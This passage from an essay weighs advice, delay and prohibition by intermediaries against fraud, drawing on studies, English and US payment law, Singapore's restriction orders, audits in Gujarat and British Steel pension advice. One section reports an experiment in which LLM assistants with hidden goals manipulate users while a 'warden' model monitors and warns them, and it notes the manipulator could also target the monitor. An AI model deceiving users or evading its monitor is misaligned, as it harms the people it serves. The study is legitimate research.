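Groups did better mostly because they caught more lies. They were about as good as individuals at recognising truths, so discussion did not simply make people suspicious of everything. In a fourth experiment, pooling people's separate opinions did not produce the improvement, so it came from the discussion itself.

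This finding counts against the simplest form of co-signing, in which two people decide separately and either can refuse. Suppose half of all statements are lies, and each of two independent approvers judges 53.5% of truths and 53.5% of lies correctly. If both must believe a statement, they catch 78% of the lies but accept only 29% of the truths, so overall they are still right 53.5% of the time. A second veto makes such poor judges stricter but no more accurate, whereas a conversation between them may make them both stricter and more accurate.

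Other studies also found that discussion helps. *Structured groups make more accurate veracity judgements than individuals* (Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues, 2021) reports that result from 250 people who assessed written statements. In *Thinking together*, people recognised fake news better after a brief group discussion than after extra time to think alone, so groups don't do better only because they take longer.

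The people in these studies were not the liar's targets, had not already promised to help him, and had no reason to want the lie to succeed. The officials who chatted for 30 seconds did have such a reason, and the chat made them agree more often without making them more honest. An approver who talks to the clerk may learn why the story sounds wrong, or may come to share the clerk's enthusiasm for it.

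### People caught up in a fraud

Surveys of fraud targets cover real money and real manipulators but have no control group. For *Exposed to Scams* (2019), DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau. Just over half had engaged with the fraudster, for example by replying. Of these, 20% said that a bank, wire-transfer service or other organisation had tried to stop the fraud. Among those who reported such an attempt, 51% lost no money.

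DeLiema and colleagues call this promising, but their other figures make it hard to interpret. In the whole sample, 30% engaged and lost nothing, while 23% engaged and lost money. So about 57% of those who engaged avoided a loss, a slightly higher share than among those who had help.

That doesn't mean the help was harmful, because a bank teller usually steps in when a customer is already at the counter. By then, many of the people who would have seen through the fraud themselves have dropped out. If 90% of the customers whom someone tried to stop would otherwise have paid, the interventions saved nearly half of those who would have paid. If only 55% would have paid, they saved about one in nine. We can't tell from the survey which percentage is closer to the truth.

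People were more likely to lose money if they had nobody to discuss the offer with or chose not to discuss it. Talking may have protected those who did, such as the respondent whose children said they were pretty sure it was a scam. But people who already have doubts have more reason to ask for advice, so the conversations may have helped less than these figures suggest.

Fraudsters expect others to step in, so they tell victims to speak to nobody and rehearse with them how to answer a bank teller's questions. Research by Which?, a British consumer organisation, found that scammers' two main tactics were creating urgency and coaching victims to get past bank warnings. An intermediary who asks predictable questions may therefore hear rehearsed lies from a customer who is otherwise honest.

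### An AI adviser against an AI manipulator

The most direct test of a second opinion against deliberate manipulation used AI as both the manipulator and the adviser. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions while chatting with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. They chose between two job candidates, between two business strategies and among three investment funds, and decided which files a coding assistant could access.

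Each participant had two conversations with an honest assistant and two with an assistant that had a hidden goal, such as getting them to hire the weaker candidate or buy a fund with a high broker's fee. Some randomly chosen participants also had a "warden", a second, weaker AI model that read the conversation and could send them private warnings but couldn't block anything.

People made the choice the manipulator wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was 45 percentage points in the investment task, 39 in the file access task and 38 in the business strategy task. The 19-point reduction in the hiring task was not statistically significant.

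The 65.4% includes people who would have made the bad choice anyway, so it overstates how many the AI persuaded. The comparison between people with and without a warden is more reliable, because similar people faced the same choices in both groups. The warden may have worked because its advice was good, or because any alert put people on their guard. Wachowiak and colleagues say their human study can't separate these explanations.

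However, people with a warden were 8.6 points less likely to make the appropriate choice when the assistant was honest. In the hiring task, the warden often mistook a fair discussion of the candidates for steering. The effect was milder in the file access task because people usually offered the assistant a narrower way to get what it needed.

Half of the conversations in the study were manipulative, so this drawback might be larger in ordinary use. If a bad choice caused by manipulation does as much harm as a good choice lost to suspicion, the warden is worthwhile only when more than about 20% of conversations are manipulative. If only 1% are, the bad choice has to do about 24 times as much harm as the lost good one for the warden to be worthwhile. That could easily be true of a large irreversible payment, but not of choosing a restaurant.

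In the same paper's simulations, AI models replaced the human decision-makers. Across 14 scenarios, manipulators succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden and 12.3% with one, but wardens also reduced honest assistants' success by 14.8 percentage points. Manipulators succeeded 13.5% of the time when the warden was no more capable than the model it protected, and 10.8% when it was as capable as the manipulator. Telling the target to be sceptical worked nearly as well as many wardens, so some of the benefit may come from suspicion alone. No single model's choices were a good guide to how people chose in the same scenarios, so these results should be considered separately from the human ones.

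The warden offers some encouragement for co-signing because it helped even though it had only the conversation, with no phone call or contract to check it against. Apparently, an observer whom nobody is flattering or rushing can notice things that the target misses in the same evidence. That advantage would shrink if the manipulator wrote messages to fool the observer too.

### A trial of human co-signers

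None of the studies described here tests a required human co-signer against a manipulator who knows about the co-signing rule. Milgram's rebels were actors who refused at scripted points, and the warden had a private channel to the person it was protecting. Under a real co-signing rule, a fraudster can write to the second approver or coach the clerk on what to tell the approver.

A trial adapted from the warden study could settle much of this. Researchers would randomly assign decision-makers to work alone, with an AI warden, with a human adviser, or with a human approver whose consent they need. The adviser and the approver would read the same conversation as the warden, so that differences in evidence would not explain the results. A further group would have an approver with her own evidence, such as the original contract. In every group, the manipulator would know the arrangement and could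 try to persuade everyone involved. The human helpers should have other work to do, because a busy approver may check less carefully than one with no other tasks.

Most requests should be genuine, and the researchers should record wrongful refusals and decision times as well as successful manipulations. If manipulation succeeded 30% of the time with the warden and 40% with a human approver, and each decision-maker faced one manipulative request, the trial would need about 350 decision-makers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Distinguishing wrongful refusal rates of 10% and 15% would take nearly 700 genuine requests in each group, again from different people. Comparing the human adviser with the human approver would show how much protection the power to refuse adds to good advice.

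## Should an intermediary advise, delay or forbid?

An adviser can protect only people who take the advice. Suppose a fraudster persuades Peter, a retired teacher, that he is helping the police investigate his bank by moving £50,000 to a "safe" account. The fraudster warns him that the bank's staff will question him, and gives him a story about a nephew who is buying a house. When the bank calls, Peter tells the story convincingly. The bank employee then describes this very scam, but the fraudster had told Peter to expect that too, so he thanks her and says he still wants to pay.

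Peter is of sound mind and the money is his. The bank suspects he is lying but can't be sure, since plenty of people help their nephews buy houses.

### The bank's duty to obey

Under English law, a bank must normally carry out a customer's payment instruction. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, from July 2023. A fraudster had deceived Fiona Philipp and her husband by claiming to work with the National Crime Agency and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms. She sent £700,000 from her Barclays account to two accounts in the United Arab Emirates, and attempts to recall the money failed. She argued that Barclays should have withheld her payments for as long as it had reasonable grounds to believe someone was trying to steal from her.

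The Court of Appeal accepted that a bank could in principle owe its customer such a duty, but the Supreme Court disagreed. It held that if a customer has the money and has authorised a payment, the bank must make it promptly, and "the wisdom or risks of its customer's payment decisions" are not the bank's concern. Mrs Philipp could continue only with a separate claim that Barclays was too slow in trying to recall the money, according to Travers Smith's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*.

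Mrs Philipp had relied on an earlier case, Quincecare, which concerned instructions from a customer's agent. A bank must not simply pay when it has reasonable grounds to think that the agent is defrauding the customer, because the customer may never have wanted the payment. Mrs Philipp, however, gave her instructions herself. In the clerk's case, the bank might owe the company a duty to stop the payment if the clerk were stealing. That duty would probably not help if the clerk honestly believed a forged email, because the clerk would not be defrauding anyone.

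A duty to refuse suspicious payments would affect all customers, although the absence of one may seem harsh on victims. If a bank had to compensate customers for each fraud it should have spotted, it would have good reason to refuse many honest payments, and customers would have to justify how they spend their own money.

The ruling leaves two ways to give a bank more power. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, the duty to pay applies "unless otherwise agreed", so a customer and a bank can write a different rule into their contract. Parliament can also change the rule for everyone. The year after the ruling, the government used powers Parliament had given it to let banks delay some payments.

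### Advice and the trusted contact

The fraudster has already prepared Peter for most of what a bank would warn him about. His daughter would be more useful because she knows that he has no nephew, which is evidence the fraudster does not control. But the bank can involve her only if it knows to ring her and has permission to discuss Peter's affairs with her.

US brokerage firms must make reasonable efforts to get the name of a "trusted contact" when an individual opens an account, under Rule 4512 of FINRA, the industry body that oversees them. The firm may call this person if it suspects exploitation or can't reach the customer, but the contact has no power over the account. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 42% of investors said they had named someone, up from 38% in 2021. Of those who had not, about half said they would be willing to.

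The main weakness of this system is that a trusted contact may be the thief. In a sample of 1,051 US cases of elder financial exploitation, a family member was a suspect in 36% of reports and a stranger in 51%. The laws therefore allow firms to call a contact but don't require it.

Customers may also not know what they have agreed to. NASAA (2026), the association of North American state securities regulators, cites FINRA's finding that some firms asked customers for a contact without explaining in writing when the firm might call that person. NASAA wants FINRA to consider requiring such an explanation.

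### Permission to delay

Calling Peter's daughter helps little if the money leaves before she answers. In 2016 NASAA approved a Model Act, a template for state laws that let brokers and investment advisers call a trusted contact and hold a suspicious withdrawal. By the end of 2020, 30 states had similar provisions. Most of these cover only firms that deal in securities, though Rininger (2023) lists seven states that also let banks and credit unions place holds.

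FINRA's Rule 2165 has given brokers a similar power nationwide since 2018. A firm may hold a payment or trade if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting a customer who is at least 65, or a younger adult who it reasonably believes is too impaired to protect their own interests. The hold can last 55 business days (about 11 weeks), or longer if a state agency asks.

Britain allows a shorter delay, but for customers of any age. Under HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), a bank can delay a payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer used fraud or dishonesty to cause it. Suppose Peter orders his payment on a Monday. The bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish those grounds and tell him about the delay, the reasons for it and anything it needs from him. It must decide whether to make the payment by the end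 of Friday, or sooner if it finishes its enquiries. It also owes him any interest or charges that the delay causes, even if it never makes the payment.

The power covers only sterling payments made wholly within the United Kingdom, so it would not have applied to Mrs Philipp's transfers.

According to EMM Legal, a government minister said the extra time would let banks "break the fraudster's spell". The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) records a concern from some payment firms that a customer who trusts the fraudster could react to a refusal by paying through another firm. These firms wanted to use the delay to change the customer's mind, and the FCA confirmed that they could.

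They also asked what to do if they were still suspicious when the four days ran out but had learned nothing new. The FCA answered that a delay does not change the terms on which a firm may refuse a payment. So if Peter sticks to his story until Friday and the bank has no other ground for refusing, it has to send the money.

British banks have had more reason to use their power to delay payments since October 2024, when payment firms became liable to reimburse victims of many frauds in which the customer authorised the payment. If a bank delays an honest payment, it owes the customer only interest and charges, which the FCA says exclude wider losses such as a missed investment. A bank that considered only these costs would delay too many payments. But banks also fear losing customers, and the FCA requires them to have an objective factual basis for suspecting fraud. An unusual payment is a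 reason to question the customer, but it does not necessarily provide that basis.

In August 2026, FINRA (2026) asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to raise the maximum hold under Rule 2165 to 145 business days, or about 29 weeks. It also proposed a "speed bump", a delay of up to ten business days, for customers of any age whom a firm reasonably believes to be victims of fraud. The SEC took comments on both proposals until 30 September. Congress has also passed a bill that would let mutual funds hold older investors' withdrawals. *Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the House approved it by 414 votes to 2 and the Senate by unanimous consent on 18 November, which left only the President's signature.

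| Power | Whom it covers | Who decides | Longest hold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Act | Older and vulnerable investors | Broker or adviser | 15 to 25 days, plus 10 if the state agrees | In 30 states by 2020 |
| FINRA Rule 2165 | Investors aged 65 or over, or impaired | Broker | 55 business days, or longer if a state agency asks | In force since 2018 |
| FINRA "speed bump" | Any adult investor | Broker | 10 business days | Filed with the SEC in August 2026 |
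| Mutual fund bill | Investors aged 65 or over, or impaired | Fund or its agent | 25 business days, or longer with a court's or state regulator's approval | Through Congress in November 2026 |
| UK payment delay | Anyone sending sterling within the UK | Bank or payment firm | Four business days after the order | In force since October 2024 |
| Singapore restriction order | Any individual | Police | 180 days | In force since July 2025 |

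### What happened in states that allowed holds

*Deputizing financial institutions to fight elder abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2023) provides the best evidence on these powers. States adopted the Model Act's provisions at different times, and 20 had not done so by the end of 2020, so the economists could compare how exploitation changed in states with and without the new powers. If reports rose by 10 in a state that adopted the law and by 15 elsewhere over the same period, they would estimate that the law prevented five reports.

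Carlin and colleagues first counted the reports of suspected elder exploitation that financial firms must send to the US Treasury. These fell after states adopted the laws. In the August 2022 draft, the fall was about 9% of the average number of reports after one year and 23% after two. An earlier draft, *Deputization* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2020), put the fall in suspected cases at 4% to 6%. Because the estimates have changed between drafts, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

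Fewer reports may not mean less abuse, because a broker who calls a customer's daughter may learn that an odd withdrawal is for a new roof and then have nothing to report. To check whether abuse itself had fallen, the economists used crimes that local police had recorded and passed to the FBI, counting only those in which the victim lost money. They compared victims aged 65 and over with victims aged 50 to 64 in the same state and month. Crimes against the older group fell by about 4% of the average after one year and 7% after two, which a change in how brokers file reports can't explain. The fall was greater for losses above $700.

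The comparison between age groups would overstate the number of crimes prevented if thieves who found older victims harder to rob turned to people in their fifties, since that would also widen the gap between the groups. The FBI data were also incomplete, as the contributing police agencies covered only about a third of the US population in 2013.

The effect was stronger where older people were more isolated, which the economists measured by Facebook friendships within a county and by the number of religious congregations per person. This pattern makes sense if a broker's questions matter most to someone who has nobody else to consult. It also fits the survey of scam targets, in which those who had talked to nobody were more likely to lose money.

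The study is limited evidence about Peter's case because the fall came in reports from banks and securities firms, which mostly concern theft by relatives and caregivers. Reports from money-transfer companies, which mostly concern overseas scams, did not fall. A call to another relative may easily expose a grandson who is emptying an account, but it may help much less when the customer has promised someone posing as a police officer to tell nobody.

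The laws also introduced holds and trusted contacts together, so the study can't separate their effects. The head of Alabama's securities division told the economists that nine out of ten cases there ended with a call to a trusted contact, and that holds were a last resort. If that is typical, much of the benefit came from better advice, although the power to hold the money may have given the advice time to work.

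The study doesn't report how many legitimate withdrawals firms delayed, so we know something about what the laws prevented but very little about how they burdened honest customers.

### Singapore's restriction orders

Singapore's police can stop someone like Peter from paying at all. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025), a police officer may issue a restriction order if he reasonably believes that a person will send money to a scammer, or withdraw cash or borrow for a scammer's benefit. The order must also be necessary to protect that person, and the police must first have tried all other ways of convincing them.

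The order goes by default to Singapore's seven major retail banks, which makes it harder for the person to pay from another account. It stops transfers, cash machine withdrawals and credit, and the person must apply to the police for money to live on. It lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times, for up to 30 days each time. The person, or anyone who shares an account with them, may appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final. The order stays in force during the appeal.

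So the police issue the order, approve the person's grocery money and hear the appeal. An outside tribunal would be a better check, though it would have to decide quickly.

Singapore's police have rarely used the power. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026), they had issued 12 orders by 15 February 2026, seven and a half months after the Act took effect. Nine were still in force. The police had lifted one because they judged that the person was no longer at risk, and two had ended after the maximum of five extensions. Ten of the 12 people asked for money for daily expenses, and the police approved their requests.

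The two expired orders are the most informative. The police can cancel an order as soon as they think the danger has passed, so in those two cases they presumably never thought it had. Some people may go on believing a scammer after up to six months of efforts to persuade them otherwise. The ministry's figures don't cover what these two people did once they could use their accounts again, so we can't tell whether the orders prevented their losses or only postponed them.

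An order that blocked only large or unusual transfers, and still allowed regular bill payments and small purchases, might be easier to justify. When a member of parliament asked about this, the minister replied that banks would have to change their systems significantly and that the government had decided not to prioritise it. That is understandable with only 12 orders, but it means the police have to shut down someone's ordinary banking to stop one transfer.

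### What each stronger power adds

Advice, delay and prohibition work best in that order, because each step reduces the number of people the next one affects. Suppose a bank flags 1,000 payments, of which 100 are frauds. It warns everyone, and 40 of the victims change their minds. It then delays the remaining payments for up to four days. During the delay, another 30 victims discover the fraud, and the bank checks and approves 850 of the 900 honest payments. Prohibition would then affect only the 30 victims and 50 honest customers who still want to pay.

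If the bank refuses all 80, it blocks 50 honest payments. If it had refused every flagged payment at the start, it would have blocked 900.

The value of these last refusals depends on what the victims do next. If half of the 30 victims pay through another bank, refusal prevents 15 frauds. Because it also blocks 50 honest payments, it does more good than harm only if blocking an honest payment does less than 30% as much harm as an average fraud (15 divided by 50). For an order that covers every bank and prevents all 30 frauds, the limit rises to 60%. But such an order also does far more harm to a person whom the police have misjudged.

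These figures are invented, but the order matters whatever the numbers are. The people who remain at the end are either thoroughly deceived victims or honest customers who can't prove their honesty, and the bank may not be able to tell them apart.

### Hiring someone to stop you

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that people could choose such a restraint for themselves. You would hire what he calls a "rationality agent" and authorise it to stop you from doing certain things, even when it can't convince you that they are unwise. You might be able to overrule the agent, but only by paying a large penalty agreed beforehand.

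The penalty is a clever idea for impulsive decisions. A gambler who has to pay £1,000 to unlock his savings may decide it isn't worth it. But Peter thinks he will lose £50,000 if he leaves the money where it is, so he would gladly pay £5,000 to move it. The penalty wouldn't stop the fraud and would add £5,000 to his losses.

Hanson worries most about how clients could hold an agent to account. You can ignore a bad adviser, but this agent has power over you precisely when you think it is wrong. He suggests limiting agents to cases where they can convince you later. For example, you might trust an uncle whose advice often seems mistaken at the time if he could usually show you afterwards that he was right. Commercial agents could publish how often their clients came to agree with them.

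That record would be easy to misread, because a persuasive agent can convince clients it was right even when it was wrong, and clients who remain angry may leave before anyone asks them. Fraud is an easier case than most because there is often a fact to discover. If Peter's bank finds out that the "safe" account belongs to a known money launderer, he can rely on that fact rather than on the bank's powers of persuasion.

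If the client never comes to agree, you could look at how the agent had treated other people and ask whether those people would have wanted it if they had been thinking clearly. Hanson admits that this is tricky. Somebody would still have to decide what they would have wanted if they were thinking clearly, which is what the original dispute was about.

Hanson also reports the objection that the arrangement might not stay voluntary. Courts or doctors might impose agents on people diagnosed with mental illness, then on debtors and people on probation. He thinks this danger might be reason enough to reject the idea.

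### The autonomy objection

Critics of holds and prohibitions argue that adults have a right to make their own decisions about their money, including bad ones. Chris Iacovella, who heads ASA, a trade group for financial firms, said that firms should be able to step in but opposed "months-long freezes" for customers who have done nothing wrong, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026). Cardozo Law School's Securities Arbitration Clinic, which represents lower-income investors harmed by fraud, shares some of this concern and asked FINRA for clearer standards that would preserve investors' autonomy.

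Many disability-rights advocates favour supported decision-making over guardianship and similar arrangements, in which somebody else decides. In supported decision-making, a disabled person chooses people to help them understand and weigh a decision but still makes it themselves. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which these advocates often cite, requires countries to ensure that disabled people have an equal right to control their own financial affairs.

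On this view, the American rules have two faults. They single people out by age or impairment, so under Rule 2165 a broker may hold a lucid 66-year-old's money but not a lucid 60-year-old's, even if both have fallen for the same lie. They also let an employee of the firm, rather than a court or a doctor, decide that a younger customer is too impaired to protect their own interests. FINRA's proposed speed bump, like the British and Singaporean powers, avoids both faults because it depends on whether there is fraud, not on the customer's age or impairment. The drawback of this equal treatment is that everybody becomes subject to the power.

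A trusted contact fits supported decision-making much better than a hold does, since the customer chooses the contact and keeps control of the account. The fit is imperfect because the firm decides when to call the contact. A supporter Peter had asked to sit with him during the bank's call would be working for him.

The usual reply is that a deceived person isn't really exercising autonomy. Mrs Philipp did not choose to give £700,000 to a criminal. John Stuart Mill made a similar point in *On Liberty* (1859). If someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill thought you could seize him without really infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the harm was possible rather than certain, Mill thought you should warn him and let him decide.

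The bank has warned Peter, but he has dismissed the warning because the fraudster told him that the bank's staff were corrupt. He doesn't believe there is a risk, so he hasn't weighed and accepted it, as Mill's traveller could. A customer who understands the danger and wants to send the money anyway would say the same things on the telephone.

I think this makes a short delay fairly easy to defend, since the delay gives Peter time to learn the facts and then leaves the decision to him. A six-month order is less easy to defend this way, because someone who has heard the evidence for months and still wants to pay is harder to describe as merely uninformed.

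### Consent in advance

Peter could have agreed restrictions with his bank before the fraudster rang. He might have told it to pay anything under £1,000 without question, to wait four days before sending more than that to a new account, and to send more than £20,000 only if his daughter agreed. The Supreme Court allows customers and banks to agree their own terms, so the bank could then refuse a payment, overriding only a choice that Peter had already decided not to trust.

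This is the best answer to the autonomy objection, but a fraudster who learns about the agreement will tell Peter to cancel it. The bank therefore has to make Peter wait before a cancellation takes effect, and the length of the wait matters. Suppose the lie has a 5% chance of being exposed each day. The fraudster then has an 81% chance of keeping Peter deceived through a four-day wait, but only a 21% chance through a 30-day one. A fraudster skilled enough to cut the daily chance of exposure to 1% would still have a 74% chance of deceiving him for 30 days.

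Longer waits do more to restrict people who have changed their minds for good reasons. Peter may have quarrelled with his daughter, or may want to help a friend buy a house this week. He was calmer when he agreed to the rule, but he may have learned something since. Letting him appeal to a second person he chose in advance would help with the quarrel, as would letting him name a solicitor instead of a relative.

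The customer must also knowingly consent to the restraint, and accepting a clause deep in the terms of a new account is not evidence of that. More than half of the investors in FINRA's survey had not named even a trusted contact, who has no power over their money, so few might choose a stronger restraint. Those most at risk might be the least likely to choose one, since people can underestimate how readily they give in to pressure, as Asch's students did. A bank could ask every customer to accept or decline the restraint, with neither as the default, to learn how many want it once they have to think about it.

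### What would settle the matter

Hanson wondered whether anyone had asked people, many years later, if they were glad that the law had forbidden them to do something. Six months and two years after holding a payment, banks could ask everyone affected whether they would want the bank to do the same again.

The survey has to include customers whose payments were genuine. Nearly everyone who learns that a hold protected their savings will be pleased, so a bank that asked only them would get a flattering result. The opinion of a customer who lost the house she was buying because the bank held her payment matters just as much. The most informative answers would come from customers who objected at the time, because a hold raises no question of autonomy when the customer doesn't mind waiting. If most of the objectors whose payments were genuine would still keep the arrangement, the objection about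 autonomy would lose much of its practical force.

Someone who values autonomy for its own sake can accept that people are often grateful for interference and still think it wrong. That person would give more weight to what people choose beforehand than to what they say later. The relevant figures would be how many customers opt into a well-explained restraint, how many cancel it when no fraudster is involved, and how many keep it after a mistaken hold.

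A customer's gratitude also doesn't show that a hold prevented anything, because the customer might have discovered the fraud unaided. To measure prevention, a bank could randomly assign flagged payments to a warning alone or a warning with a four-day delay, and track the victims' losses for a year, including money they sent through other banks. Comparing the two groups would show what the delay added to the warning, which the Model Act study could not.

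Researchers could test holds more cheaply by using the age limit in FINRA's Rule 2165. The rule lets brokers hold a payment for a healthy customer aged 65 but not for one aged 64, so a sharp drop in losses at the 65th birthday would suggest that holds work. Researchers would have to allow for other things that change at about that age, such as retirement. They should also collect the data soon, because if the SEC approves the speed bump, brokers will be able to delay suspicious payments for customers under 65 too.

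## Can an intermediary be kept loyal?

Peter's daughter can protect him from the fraudster only if she acts in his interest. If she hopes to inherit his savings, she may object to payments he has good reason to make. Banks, financial advisers and guardians also have their own interests.

An intermediary can fail the person it should protect in three ways. First, the wrong party may pay it, or its fee may depend on its giving a particular answer. Second, the manipulator may choose it, win it over or take the job himself. Third, it may use its power for its own benefit, with no manipulator involved. An intermediary's divided loyalty can be written openly into an ordinary fee agreement, whereas co-signers who take bribes have to hide them.

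### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on who should choose and pay a checker comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures the pollution from the plant's pipes and chimneys, and reports to the state regulator. The auditor's job is to protect the public, but the plant chose and paid the auditor.

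The Gujarat High Court, which set up the system, anticipated this danger and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could also lose their certificates. These safeguards were not enough. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing all the samples at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000. So many auditors had presumably reported readings they never took.

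Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly chose about half of 473 plants and worked with the regulator to change the system for them (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

| | Ordinary audits | Audits in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in year one; 35,000 to 52,500 in year two, depending on accuracy |
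| Who re-checked | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, for a random 20% of readings |

The colleges arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. They never audited plants of this class themselves, so they had no customers to please there. Each plant had a 20% chance of such a visit, which the economists called a back-check, so an auditor who falsified one reading at each of ten plants would have had an 89% chance of a back-check on at least one of them.

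Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, including 73% as only just within it. The colleges found 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit.

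The new system cut these false readings by about 80%, but auditors still put 39% of plants just under the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned them to. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants also polluted less once they faced honest auditors. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, though the estimate falls to 0.14 if a few extreme readings count for less. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants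 far over the limit, and it suggests that honest reports change little unless somebody acts on them.

The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the economists did not randomise its timing. They argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody re-checked them. And if plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep winning customers despite the back-checks.

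### Compulsory pension advice

A defined-benefit pension pays a guaranteed income for life, based on the member's salary and years of service. Since 2015, British members have had to take advice from a regulated adviser before exchanging a pension worth more than £30,000 for a pot of money they can spend or invest. The adviser cannot forbid the exchange.

Most pension scheme members who were advised to stay did so. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Pension transfer advice* (2020) reports that nearly 235,000 people took transfer advice between April 2015 and September 2018, and that 69% of the advice was to transfer. This implies that about 73,000 people were advised to stay, of whom about 9,500, or 13%, transferred anyway. The larger danger was that an adviser would tell people to transfer when they should have stayed.

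This happened to many members of the British Steel Pension Scheme. In 2017 the steelmaker Tata Steel, which was losing money, separated from the scheme. Members had a few months to decide what to do, and many no longer trusted the company. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the British Steel Pension Scheme* (2022), 7,834 members transferred out, taking an average of £365,000 each, compared with an average of 166 members a year over the previous ten years. About 95% of those who left had taken regulated advice.

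The FCA later reviewed 192 of these cases. It judged 47% of the advice unsuitable and 21% suitable, and the remaining files contained too little information to tell. In a later compensation scheme, the advice firms had to review their own work and judged 49% of it unsuitable, according to the FCA's *British Steel Pension Scheme transfers* (2024). The firms had no reason to exaggerate this figure, because they owed compensation to any client who had lost money through unsuitable advice.

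Most of the advisers earned a fee only if the member transferred, and a fee of nearly £10,000 was not unusual for an average-sized transfer. If a third of an adviser's clients would benefit from transferring and the fee is £10,000, an honest adviser earns an average of £3,333 per client, while one who tells everybody to transfer earns £10,000. If each client instead pays £3,333 whatever the advice, the honest adviser earns the same as before and the dishonest one gains nothing by lying.

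The fee can't be the whole explanation, because most advisers elsewhere charged the same way, and the FCA found only 17% of advice unsuitable across the wider market. The steelworkers also faced a deadline, alarming rumours and local advisers with little experience of such transfers. In 30% of cases a third party had introduced the member to the adviser. One steelworker, whom the National Audit Office calls John, had a pension worth £600,000 after 38 years. His adviser offered him rugby tickets and a night away if he agreed to transfer. He signed after two 20-minute meetings, and within about three years his pension had lost £80,000.

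The advice rule may even have made others less watchful. The Pensions Regulator, a trade union and the scheme's administrators all told auditors that they had expected the rule to protect members. In December 2017, a joint letter to about 12,000 members warned them about investment scams and reminded them to take advice, but did not mention that the advice itself might be bad. Hardly anyone was checking the advisers. Of the 369 firms that advised these members, only five were large enough to have regular contact with the FCA.

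The clients were poor judges of their advisers too. By March 2022 only a quarter of those advised to transfer had complained. Many did not know whether the advice had been bad, and one told the FCA that complaining would put him "in an awkward position with my adviser". The Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner later found that the FCA's response had not been robust, proactive or timely enough.

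### Equal fees and a power to refuse

In October 2020, the FCA banned advisers from charging a fee only if the client transferred their pension. Advisers must now charge the same amount whether or not they recommend a transfer, with exceptions for some people who could not otherwise afford advice. The argument for the ban is strong, but *The future of DB transfer advice*, a commentary by the law firm RPC, notes that the FCA accepted it had no data showing that these fees created a conflict of interest.

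According to the National Audit Office, advisers recommended a transfer in 58% of cases in the year before the ban and 63% in the year after. The ban may still have improved advice. The number of people taking full advice fell by 40%, and those who dropped out may have been mainly people who would have been told to stay and didn't want to pay £3,333 to hear it. To find out whether advice improved, the FCA would have to compare samples of files from before and after the ban.

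The ban also left in place another reason for advisers to favour transfers, the yearly charge for managing the client's money afterwards. The FCA therefore required advisers to consider moving the money into the client's workplace pension, where the client is less likely to need continuing advice, and to explain why any alternative they recommended would be better.

Trustees of the pension scheme that the member wants to leave are better placed to refuse a transfer, because they don't depend on an adviser's fee and a scammer can't choose them. Until 2021 they had little power to stop a member with a legal right to transfer. *The Occupational and Personal Pension Schemes (Conditions for Transfers) Regulations 2021* (2021) now lets them refuse if they find a "red flag", such as an unsolicited approach that pressures the member to move. If they find an "amber flag", such as unclear or very high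 fees, the member must take free official guidance before going ahead.

The UK Government's *Protecting Pension Savers* (2026) estimates that the rules have prevented about 2,000 transfers that might have involved fraud. They have also delayed legitimate transfers. By 2025, more than a third of the guidance appointments took place only because the new scheme had overseas investments, as many legitimate schemes do. The government has proposed that overseas investments should no longer count as a warning sign, and that trustees should have more freedom to approve transfers to reputable schemes.

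It also wants trustees to be able to refuse a transfer into an employer's scheme if the member's evidence doesn't show a link with that employer. The Society of Pension Professionals replied that members who provide only part of the evidence would still get an amber flag, according to International Adviser's *UK plans to protect savers from scams ‘unlikely’ to work*. A scammer could then coach a victim through the guidance appointment, much as Peter's fraudster coached him for the bank's call.

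These powers would probably have stopped few of the British Steel transfers, because they target scams rather than bad advice from regulated firms. John's transfer might have been an exception because of the rugby tickets, since an incentive to transfer is now a red flag.

### A solicitor for the guarantor

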